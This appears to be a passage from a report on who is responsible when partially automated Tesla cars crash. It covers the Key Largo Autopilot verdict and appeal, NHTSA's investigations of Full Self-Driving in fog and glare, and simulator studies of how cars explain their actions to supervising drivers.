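| Who steered | Software, until 1.65 seconds before impact | Software at first; unclear after the abandoned turn |
| Braking by cruise control | Tesla says suspended; plaintiffs disputed how much of Autopilot the pedal switched off | Driver had taken over the speed |
| Emergency braking | Did not activate; the parties disputed whether it was available | Not covered in the NTSB's preliminary findings |

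In Key Largo, McGee was setting the speed and the software was steering. Braking was quite possibly McGee's responsibility alone, and he was looking for his phone. Mode awareness means knowing which functions are active, and therefore which tasks are the driver's. McGee had one direct aid to it. After six seconds of override, and 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake.

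Tesla and the court count the other alerts differently. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) lists one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. The court's account includes no alerts after the braking message except the one when Autopilot switched off. Both accounts can be right only if the remaining three alerts came in the nine seconds before the braking message. In that case, McGee heard no alert in the last minute, and he could not have seen a dashboard message while his head was below the dashboard.

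McGee also could not have worked out whether emergency braking was available, since lawyers and experts with the car's data still disagreed about it six years later. According to Tesla, the owner's manual explained that emergency braking responded only to obstacles in the car's own lane. McGee needed that fact most, but he admitted at trial that he had never opened the manual.

The Katy driver had a stronger cue, if he was conscious. Pressing a pedal to the floor feels very different from touching it lightly, and a driver doing 70 mph past houses can tell he is going too fast without looking at a display. It is less clear what he could have known about the steering. According to the complaint's description of the system, the software should still have been steering when the car abandoned its left turn. The car may have been going too fast to make the turn, or he may have moved the wheel himself.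 Either way, a driver who expected the software to keep following the route would have been wrong.

### Tesla's case

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the Key Largo crash. Each time he switched Autopilot on, he got a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, and he had accepted these terms before first using it. He had braked for the junction's stop sign dozens of times. On the night of the crash he was speeding, and he kept his foot on the accelerator while he felt around for his phone. Sensors detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so the car's data indicated that he was driving.

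The plaintiffs claimed that the design was defective because Autopilot worked on a road for which Tesla had not intended it, it checked the driver's hands but not his eyes, and its emergency braking ignored obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that in 2019 more than 70 models offered driver assistance, but only one, a hands-free Cadillac, restricted it to mapped roads, and only four monitored the driver with a camera. Tesla tested the best-rated cars of that year and found that none would have avoided the collision. The Model S had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which collects data for developing future features and cannot brake or steer. Braking for everything near the road would cause more phantom braking, and drivers would stop heeding the warnings.

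Some of Tesla's defense is hard to rebut. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that switching Autopilot off on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Drivers of ordinary cars also run the same stop sign. Tesla also reasonably argues that a company may decide not to offer a safety feature if it can be held liable for every driver who misuses it.

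The 23 strikeouts are the weak point in Tesla's case. They gave Tesla a record of this driver repeatedly failing to supervise, whereas its argument about foolproof cars concerns reckless drivers in general, whom no manufacturer can identify in advance. The penalty Tesla had designed also lasted about as long as it takes to shift into park and back. The comparison with other manufacturers doesn't help Tesla much either, because although its methods were normal for 2019, the Cadillac shows that a stricter one was already possible.

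### The verdict and the appeal

Judge Bloom let the case go to trial in June 2025. Stempel (2025), reporting for Reuters, quotes her view that McGee's fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn him. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) explains that the manual's warnings seemed unambiguous to her, but the plaintiffs argued that they were hard to access. Drivers could read the manual only on the car's touchscreen.

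In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Marquette Law School Faculty Blog (2025) gives the split). McGee was not a defendant, because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla's bill came in two parts:

- **Compensatory damages**, which make good a loss. Tesla owed only its third, which came to $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.
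- **Punitive damages**, which punish. The jury set these at $200 million, for Tesla alone.

Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the roughly $243 million total. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026, and the Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026)).

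The punitive damages look like the more vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of something close to criminal recklessness, and Tesla points out that a state appeals court refused punitive damages in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, the lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash. Even if punitive damages are upheld, Tesla argues, state law caps them at three times its share of the compensation, or about $127 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the award makes no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. That argument is less persuasive, because the jury punished Tesla for its own conduct, which could be very bad even if McGee's was worse.

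### Rulings on the names and the marketing

Tesla's marketing entered the Key Largo trial indirectly. Judge Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car because there was no evidence that McGee had heard Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot or seen a Tesla commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". His ideas about Autopilot came from the car itself and from videos he had probably watched online, one of which showed people driving with their hands off the wheel.

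But one test for a design defect in Florida is whether a product performs as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Judge Bloom therefore admitted Musk's general statements about Autopilot as evidence of what consumers expected, but excluded those clearly about the future. Tesla complains in its motion that the plaintiffs ignored this limit. The Eleventh Circuit may have to decide whether the evidence was admissible, but its ruling on that would not establish whether the marketing was misleading.

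In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot and Full Self-Driving deceptively, and it threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. By late February 2026, according to a Claims Journal headline, Tesla had avoided the suspension after it stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing. Tesla also faces a class action over what it said about Full Self-Driving between October 2016 and August 2024. The Next Web reports that a court has certified the class, which allows buyers to sue together but does not decide the case.

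Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving after regulators objected to the original. The added word fairly describes the driver's duty, which McGee already knew. But he could not have learned from any product name that emergency braking would not respond to a car parked beyond the end of the road.

### Tracking and tracing, taken separately

On the proximity scale, the reason closest to the car's behaviour in Key Largo was McGee's wish to go faster, and the car responded to it exactly. It did not respond to his more distant reason, which was to get home without killing anyone. Under the tracking condition, the driver can make up for that, but McGee wasn't looking at the road, so he and the car together failed to meet the condition.

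The car also failed to respond to one of Tesla's own reasons. As at Williston, the software worked on a road for which the manual did not intend it. Tesla would answer that it also wanted to leave the decision to the driver, and that the car followed this reason perfectly. Tesla's engineers built only this second reason into the car.

Drivers should still be able to override the system. One of the Tesla owners interviewed in 2022 kept a foot on the accelerator so that the car could not brake for no reason. If the car ignored the pedal, drivers would lose authority they need to supervise it. But pressing the pedal also stops the car from braking, which a driver who only wants to go a little faster may not intend.

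In Katy, whether the car tracked human reasons depends on which account is true. If the driver wanted speed, the car responded to his reasons but not to anyone else's, including those of the woman in the front room. If he had passed out, he had no reasons for the car to track, and it was responding only to the weight of his foot. According to the complaint, the pressure on the pedal increased gradually, which seems more like a deliberate act than the result of passing out, although that is the prosecution's reading of the data.

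The tracing condition requires one person with both an understanding of the system and an awareness of their moral responsibility. McGee nearly met the second requirement, since he accepted before and after the crash that he was responsible for the driving. But he only partly understood the system, and he lacked the understanding that mattered. Tesla's engineers understood the system's limits very well, and the company had records of McGee's habits. Whether anyone there felt morally responsible for him is unknown, since the motion, like the disclaimers in the earlier crashes, may reflect only legal caution. The Delft group found the same split between knowledge and responsibility when scoring earlier crashes.

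There is too little evidence to reach a conclusion about the Katy driver. His searches suggest that he knew the system was cautious, and the alleged override at the stop sign suggests that he knew how to get around it. Neither shows that he knew what would happen to the steering if he floored the accelerator in the middle of a turn. If the prosecutors are right, he hardly needed to know this, because a driver can see that going 73 mph in a cul-de-sac may kill someone without understanding the software.

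### The moral crumple zone

Elish drew on accidents in older automated systems to develop her idea of the moral crumple zone, in which an operator takes the blame for a system they no longer control. One was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a control panel light showed that a valve had been sent a signal to close, although the valve was stuck open. Another was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. In both cases, much of the public blame fell on the operators. Elish argues that control had spread across designers, instruments and software, but people kept their habit of blaming the nearest human.

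Experiments suggest that the public tends to blame the human more when a driver and an automated car both make mistakes. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied whether each was a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was doing the right thing until the second overrode it, and participants blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it. When one of these drivers was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

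*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Niek Beckers and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people make allowances for how automation affects a driver's abilities. Participants assigned responsibility for a crash to the driver, the car and the manufacturer, and judged how well the driver could have avoided it. They recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still held the driver primarily responsible. This is more troubling than the first result, because it means that telling people about the limits of human supervision may not change whom they blame.

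The Katy case resembles the stories in which a human wrongly overrides a machine, and the Key Largo case is closer to those in which both fail. The Key Largo jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault, which fits the pattern for the second kind of story. But participants in an experiment read a short story, whereas the jurors heard experts from both sides and saw McGee's strikeouts. They still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. A full trial may correct some of the bias, at least when the plaintiffs can afford one. Tesla had settled many similar cases or persuaded courts to dismiss them.

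Neither driver is a good example of a moral crumple zone. Elish's operators had little power over what happened, but McGee had a clear view for 11 seconds and a working brake pedal, and the Katy driver, if he was conscious, was causing the danger himself. The test-track drivers who watched the road but waited too long for the car to brake deserve more sympathy.

### Causing, deserving blame and having to pay

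Responsibility meant at least three things in these cases. Causal responsibility concerns what made a difference to the outcome. McGee's foot on the accelerator made a difference, and perhaps Tesla's decision to let Autopilot work on that road did too. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could do. Legal responsibility concerns who must pay or go to prison under local law.

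Some forms of legal responsibility are closer to moral blame than others. Under Florida's strict product liability law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective design even if its engineers took every care, because the test concerns the product, not their conduct. Tesla's third of the compensation doesn't show that the jury thought anyone at Tesla was morally to blame. The punitive damages are much closer to moral blame, and so is the manslaughter charge in Texas, which requires prosecutors to prove that the driver was reckless and carries 2 to 20 years in prison.

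The jury's percentages are also easy to misread as measures of blame or control. They have to add up to 100 because they divide the damages, but blame and control have no fixed total. Two people who together push a car off a cliff can each be fully to blame, and a driver and a manufacturer can each have had too little control. If McGee and Autopilot had both been faultless, the jury would have had nothing to divide. Once it found fault on both sides, it had to assign the full 100 percent, which makes it look as if all the responsibility had been accounted for.

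In the last minute before the crash on Card Sound Road, the driver was responsible for braking but thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The people who knew it might not stop were not in the car. Six years later, the jury could assign 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to the manufacturer without finding that either had been in meaningful control.

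## Warnings about fog and glare in Tesla's Full Self-Driving

McGee did not know that his car might fail to brake for a parked vehicle. A driver using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in fog or low sun has a similar problem, because the car relies on cameras alone and she can't tell how much they are picking up. The car should warn her when the cameras can no longer pick up enough. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether it does so in time. The agency has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, but has not decided whether the cars have a defect.

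### What the car should tell the driver

Tesla's cars used to have a forward radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching to cameras only and developed a "degradation detection system" to go with them, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). This system must detect from the camera images when glare, fog or dust is hiding too much of the road, and alert the driver early enough to respond.

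A message such as "Cameras dazzled, take over" would be about the plainest example of a usable explanation if it came in time, because it gives the driver one fact and implies one action. Although Tesla could reasonably reply that she can see fog for herself and should already be on her guard, her eyes and the cameras don't fail at the same moment. In glare, she can lower the sun visor or put on sunglasses and see the road fairly well while the camera records a white blur.

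At Level 2, the driver also has to decide whether conditions suit the system. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), its first letter to Tesla about the crashes, that the drivers may not have known this decision was theirs.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars on 17 October 2024. Tesla had reported four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives no further details of either crash.

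At that stage, the alleged defect was that the car failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA had reworded it as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. This changed the complaint from one about how the automation drives to one about the information the driver has when supervising it.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

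In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings concern particular crashes, and it is still only an allegation that the same weakness is a safety defect in 3.2 million cars. NHTSA counts any crash in which FSD was engaged during the 15 seconds before impact, so FSD did not necessarily cause every crash on its list.

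Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* states that failures occurred both before and after software updates, but NHTSA wrote only that the data raise concerns about both versions.

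In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has since asked for the test results. Even if Tesla's claim is true, the capability may not help much with fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

Tesla's best defence may be its overall safety record. By its own count, cars using FSD travel about 6.0 million miles per major collision, compared with 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Nobody has independently audited these figures, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), and an average over all weather could hide a serious weakness in fog. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the last five seconds before it. Tesla would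 therefore leave out a crash that happened six seconds after FSD handed over control, but NHTSA's investigation could include it. NHTSA suspects that its own list of crashes is also incomplete, because Tesla described limitations in its data that made such crashes hard to identify.

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026, with answers due on 12 August. It later extended the deadline to 23 September for the eight requests listed in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The answers may never become public. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the analysis as under way, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or the closure of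 the investigation.

### Why poor visibility is hard to detect

The software has to judge the quality of the images from the images themselves. An empty road in haze can look almost the same as one with a grey car hidden in it. Radar could provide a check, because an echo from a vehicle the cameras had missed would show that something was wrong. But radar also produces misleading echoes. Elon Musk told Electrek's editor that ordinary radar did more harm than good, though he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone.

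One of NHTSA's July requests concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. That may be right, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is poor evidence of what they are.

Any detector must also balance missed hazards against false alarms. In a hypothetical example, visibility is dangerously poor for the cameras in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A detector catches 95% of those minutes but also gives an alert in 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it would give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in ten would be correct. Drivers would soon learn to ignore all the alerts.

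In its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the actual counts of correct alerts, false alarms and misses. The agency also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false alarms, and the unnecessary braking they cause, led the system to miss more real hazards.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, possibly because of false alarms. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A silent alert is less annoying when it is wrong, but a driver who is watching the road, as she should be, will miss it.

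Some of Tesla's public statements could also make drivers less likely to act on an alert. NHTSA listed 15 statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed either statement would have little reason to take over in fog.

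### How much notice a driver needs

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) towards a stationary vehicle. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s². These are illustrative values for an alert driver on a dry road.

- **Distance while reacting:** 27.8 × 1.5 = 42 metres
- **Distance while braking:** 27.8² ÷ (2 × 7) = 55 metres

The driver needs about 97 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in about 3.5 seconds at 100 km/h. If the warning comes when the hazard is closer than that, she cannot stop before reaching it.

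If the warning is a text message, she also has to notice it, look down and read it. The table shows the speed at which she would hit the vehicle, assuming that these steps take two seconds and that she begins to react only afterwards.

| Warning before reaching the vehicle | Distance | Reacts to a familiar sound | Reads a message first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 28 m | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
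| 2 seconds | 56 m | 86 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 83 m | 49 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 3.5 seconds | 97 m | Stops | 100 km/h |
| 4.5 seconds | 125 m | Stops | 70 km/h |
| 5.5 seconds | 153 m | Stops | Stops |

With 3.5 seconds' warning, a driver who recognises the sound can just stop in time, while one who reads a message first hits the vehicle at full speed. The second driver might still avoid the crash by steering into the next lane if it is free. On a damp road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², even the driver who reacts to the sound needs about five seconds' warning.

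NHTSA has not published how many seconds of warning the drivers in the nine crashes had. If "immediately before the crash" means a second or two, a driver at motorway speed could not have stopped, however clear the alert was.

The software's delays add to the driver's. In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise the problem after an obscurity comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. If those steps took three seconds in total, a driver who has to read a message would need 8.5 seconds, or about 236 metres, from when the obscurity came into view.

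In fog, the driver may also be unable to see far enough ahead to stop in time. If she can see only 80 metres ahead, she has to drive at about 88 km/h or less to stop for whatever appears, even if she is fully attentive and driving manually. The system should therefore warn her when visibility deteriorates, before there is any obstacle to brake for. It could do this where fog thickens gradually, but it may be unable to warn her in advance when the car comes round a bend into low sun or enters a sudden cloud of dust.

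The car could also slow down by itself, since reducing its speed from 100 to 70 km/h would cut the stopping distance from 97 to 56 metres. The drivers in the test-track study had about 60 metres at up to 70 km/h, so by this calculation they had just enough room to brake if they didn't read anything first.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), this version handles speed better in bad weather, which could give drivers more time if it means the car slows down. But Tesla also made attention monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles. A driver who is looking at her phone when the alert comes will probably need more than 1.5 seconds to react.

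### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into reports that FSD had broken traffic laws. It covers about 2.9 million cars, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports that might be relevant. People alleged that cars had run red lights, entered oncoming lanes or driven straight on from turn-only lanes. In February 2026 the agency gave Tesla more time for some of its answers (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). CNA still called the investigation a probe in September.

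As part of this investigation, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) also asks whether the car's warnings are "accurate, conspicuous and sufficiently timely" for a driver to supervise safely. For each incident, Tesla must state how long before the violation the first alert came and how the car had shown the driver what it was about to do. For the crashes, Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately, even without a proper warning. Whether the driver and car together meet the tracking condition depends on much the same question.

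When a car mistakes a red light for a green one, its cameras may be working perfectly, so nothing triggers a warning. The driver can see that the light is red but can't tell whether the car will stop.

If the driver waits to see whether the car will brake for a red light, she has almost no time to spare. A car that is doing 60 km/h and normally brakes for lights at a fairly firm 3 m/s² would start braking 46 metres before the line. The driver, with the same reaction time and hard braking as before, needs 45 metres to stop. If she takes half a second to notice that the car isn't slowing, she crosses the line at about 35 km/h. She could brake first at every red light, but then the car would no longer be handling the lights for her.

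The driver could wait safely if the car showed her earlier whether it was planning to stop. Version 15 has a new display that shows a computer-generated video of the car's surroundings and what FSD is planning to do. Tesla says that the network that drives the car also generates the video. If the network misreads a light, the display might reveal the mistake before the car acts on it. In fog, however, the same network might generate a convincing picture of a clear road. Either way, the driver would have to take her eyes off the road to look at the display.

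## Experiments on telling drivers what the car is doing and why

A display of what the car is about to do, like the one in version 15 of Full Self-Driving, helps a driver supervise only if it makes her better at intervening. Researchers have tested spoken and displayed explanations for more than a decade, but they have mostly measured whether people like the explanations or trust the car, and less often whether the explanations help drivers notice that the car is wrong.

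### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment with 64 students aged 18 to 27 in a driving simulator at Stanford University. The students steered and controlled the speed themselves on a 12-kilometre course. The car's only intervention was to brake when a collision was imminent, for example because someone had walked into the road. About a second before the car braked, the students heard one of three spoken messages or none, depending on their group.

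| | Reason not given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| **Action not given** | Silence | "Obstacle ahead" |
| **Action given** | "Car is braking" | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" |

Students who heard only the action ("Car is braking") drove over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard the reason. At most, the experiment shows that announcing the action without the reason can make driving worse. It doesn't show that giving only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") is safer than silence, because adding the reason made no difference among students who did not hear the action.

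Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to steering, which was entirely their own job. This is only a plausible guess, because the study did not measure what the students believed. The drivers on the Volvo test track who waited for their car to brake may have made a similar mistake.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, and found a significant difference only in the one for road edges. The published figures give a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the messages had no effect) of about 0.011, slightly above the printed "less than 0.01". Correcting for six comparisons would raise it to about 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

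Students who heard a reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable, by about 3 points out of 40. Koo and colleagues also report that students who heard both the action and the reason drove most safely but felt worst. The printed numbers don't support the claim about feelings, because higher scores are supposed to mean better feelings and this group's score is higher. The p-value for this result should also be about 0.02, not below 0.001 as printed. The researchers may have forgotten to reverse the scale, in which case their description is right, but the finding is too uncertain to design a car around.

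The students were driving and the car was only a backup, so they were not supervising it as drivers do at Level 2. The car also braked for real hazards, so no message could have helped a student catch it making a mistake.

### A reason, or just more time?

At Level 3, an explanation has to update the driver on a scene she may not have been watching. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021), 23 people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards roadworks. A beep 15 seconds before the roadworks signalled them to take over. Each participant tried four versions and then ranked them from 1 (best) to 4.

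| Version | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Average rank | Time pressure (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.6 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.5 |
| Advance notice | Notice that a request is coming | Beep | 1.87 | 2.5 |
| Both | Notice and explanation | Beep | 1.70 | 5.4 |

Thirteen participants ranked the version with both advance notice and an explanation first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. But the version with both did not rank significantly higher than advance notice alone, and an explanation after the beep did not rank significantly higher than the beep alone. Participants clearly wanted more time, but it is much less certain whether they also wanted the reason. Eight complained that the version with both took too long or contained too much information.

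The length of the explanations probably mattered. One explanation described an erratic red car, mentioned that its driver might be ill or drunk, and ended with the instruction to take over. It is 35 words long in English translation, which takes 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. Someone who heard it after the beep would have been listening to it for nearly all of the 15 seconds available for the takeover. One participant had understood the beep but then "forgot because the explanation distracted me".

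Wiehr and colleagues planned to test 48 people, but the pandemic closed their university. They report preferences, workload and trust, but do not report how quickly or well participants took over. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. They cite earlier experiments on behaviour, in which an early alert made people look at the road more before a handover, and early explanations of a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses.

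Advance notice could also help at Level 2 when the car can anticipate a limit. For example, a map might show roadworks with repainted lines 30 seconds before the car reaches them. But Wiehr and colleagues concede that no system can predict 30 seconds ahead that somebody will run a red light.

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a later Level 3 experiment, did measure driving. It compared a basic interface with an explanatory one among 64 people in a simulator. Those with the explanatory interface took over no faster, but they steered more steadily, with 58% less deviation in steering angle. They also trusted the car far more. If the ratings were normally distributed, the average person with explanations trusted the car more than about 92% of those without. Steadier steering would be just as valuable after a warning at Level 2, but an interface that explains takeover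 requests cannot help when the car makes no request.

For passengers, the main question is whether an explanation makes the ride acceptable. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a study of Level 4 driving, notes that earlier experiments linked explanations to greater trust when the car gave them before acting, but not in one where it gave them afterwards. Early explanations probably also matter to a supervising driver, because she may need to stop the action.

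### Making silent failures visible

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested the situation that is hardest for a Level 2 driver. In their simulator, 48 drivers supervised a car through a town and met six hazards that the automation failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. No alarm sounded. A head-up display, which overlays graphics on the driver's view of the road, gave each of four groups different information:

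- nothing;
- coloured boxes around the objects that the car had detected;
- a green line along the path that the car planned to take over the next 3 to 5 seconds;
- both the boxes and the line.

When the car failed, the display either drew no box around the hazard or ran the green line straight through it, and the driver had to notice the mismatch herself. The test-track drivers lacked a continuous display roughly like this one.

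Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation about 0.6 points higher than those who saw nothing; ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7. They also rated it higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the line, possibly because the fuller display was cluttered. Across all groups, drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events Wang and colleagues counted, but the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did.

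Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by raising drivers' awareness, which made a takeover more likely. But drivers rated their awareness after each event. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably report that she was well aware of him, so the success may have produced the high rating. Wang and colleagues mention this kind of bias among their limitations. They also cite an earlier experiment in which showing the planned path on the windscreen did improve responses to silent failures, so the idea has some other support.

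Their conclusion that there was a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers were more aware in the dark, is harder to accept because their tables show lower awareness and fewer successful takeovers at night.

The experiment was also too small to establish whether such displays prevent crashes. Researchers would need about 130 drivers with a display and 130 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that it halves the 28% crash rate on the Volvo track. Wang and colleagues had 12 drivers per display and estimated that they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Giving each driver six failures yields more data, but after a practice failure and a few more, drivers expect the next one.

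The researchers also recorded the drives beforehand and added the boxes and lines themselves, so the displays always showed the failure correctly. In a real car, the display would depend on the same software that was failing. Boxes could also mislead when the car detects an obstacle but does not respond to it. The Tesla in the Key Largo crash had detected the parked Tahoe, and a box around it might have convinced an attentive driver that the car would brake. Showing the car's planned path running through the Tahoe would have been a better warning.

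### Showing how certain the car is

The car could instead display its confidence, for example as a bar that shrinks when the cameras have trouble making out the lane markings. Experiments on such displays have found different effects on trust. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised awareness and trust in an earlier experiment. Tove Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars and found that drivers trusted the automation less but took control sooner.

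Helldin's result may be better for a Level 2 driver. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current situation, so it ought to fall when the system is performing poorly. The symbol may have been easier to understand, but greater trust alone is not a reason to prefer it.

Uncertainty bars also don't show what the uncertainty is about, which matters because a driver would search the road differently for a faint lane marking than for a possible pedestrian. Designers have tried overlaying the information on the scene instead. One overlay, which coloured the parts of the scene by type, improved drivers' awareness without changing their trust or mental load.

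A confidence display has to be accurate as well as clear. If the car shows 90% confidence in 1,000 situations, it should handle about 900 of them properly. Even then, the display may not help with the worst silent failures, in which the software is confident and wrong.

### What the driver can do with each kind of information

The experiments mix several kinds of information, and each kind could change a different decision. The examples and judgements in this table are original to this report.

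| Content | Example | Decision it could change | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action | "Braking" | Rarely any, since the driver can feel the car brake | About half a second of speech |
| Reason | "Vehicle ahead" | Whether to let the car continue or override it | A second of speech, then a look to check |
| Next intention | A line showing the planned path | Whether to intervene before the car acts | Repeated glances, fewer if the line is in her view of the road |
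| Confidence | A shrinking bar | How closely to watch, and whether to hold the wheel more firmly | A glance, plus working out what is uncertain |
| Limit reached | "Cameras dazzled" | Whether to go on using the automation | Low if rare, high if there are many false alarms |
| Action required | "Steer now" | What to do in the next second or two | Very low, but she has no time to check it |

Telling drivers what the car is doing is most useful when they can't feel it, as with the message to McGee that cruise control would not brake. A message such as "Car is braking" mostly duplicates what the driver feels a moment later.

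Telling the driver the car's reasons and intentions helps her supervise it because she can compare them with the road, provided she is looking at it. Being told an intention gives her a chance to stop a manoeuvre before it begins, whereas a reason usually comes when the action is already under way.

When very little time is left, the message should start with the required action. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both the action and the reason in critical situations, but "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, and a car at 100 km/h travels 78 metres while it plays. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds, or 22 metres. In the Stanford simulator, the voice started about a second before the car braked, so at that speaking rate the longer message would still have been playing when braking began.

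Longer explanations can still be useful before or after a drive. In *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze report a user study in which people who learned why a car had done one thing rather than another did better than other groups in nearly every type of driving event. One such explanation might be "The car slowed instead of changing lanes because a motorcycle was alongside". A driver could learn a lot from these explanations in an app at home, but would have little time for them on the motorway.

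### A car that brakes for no visible reason

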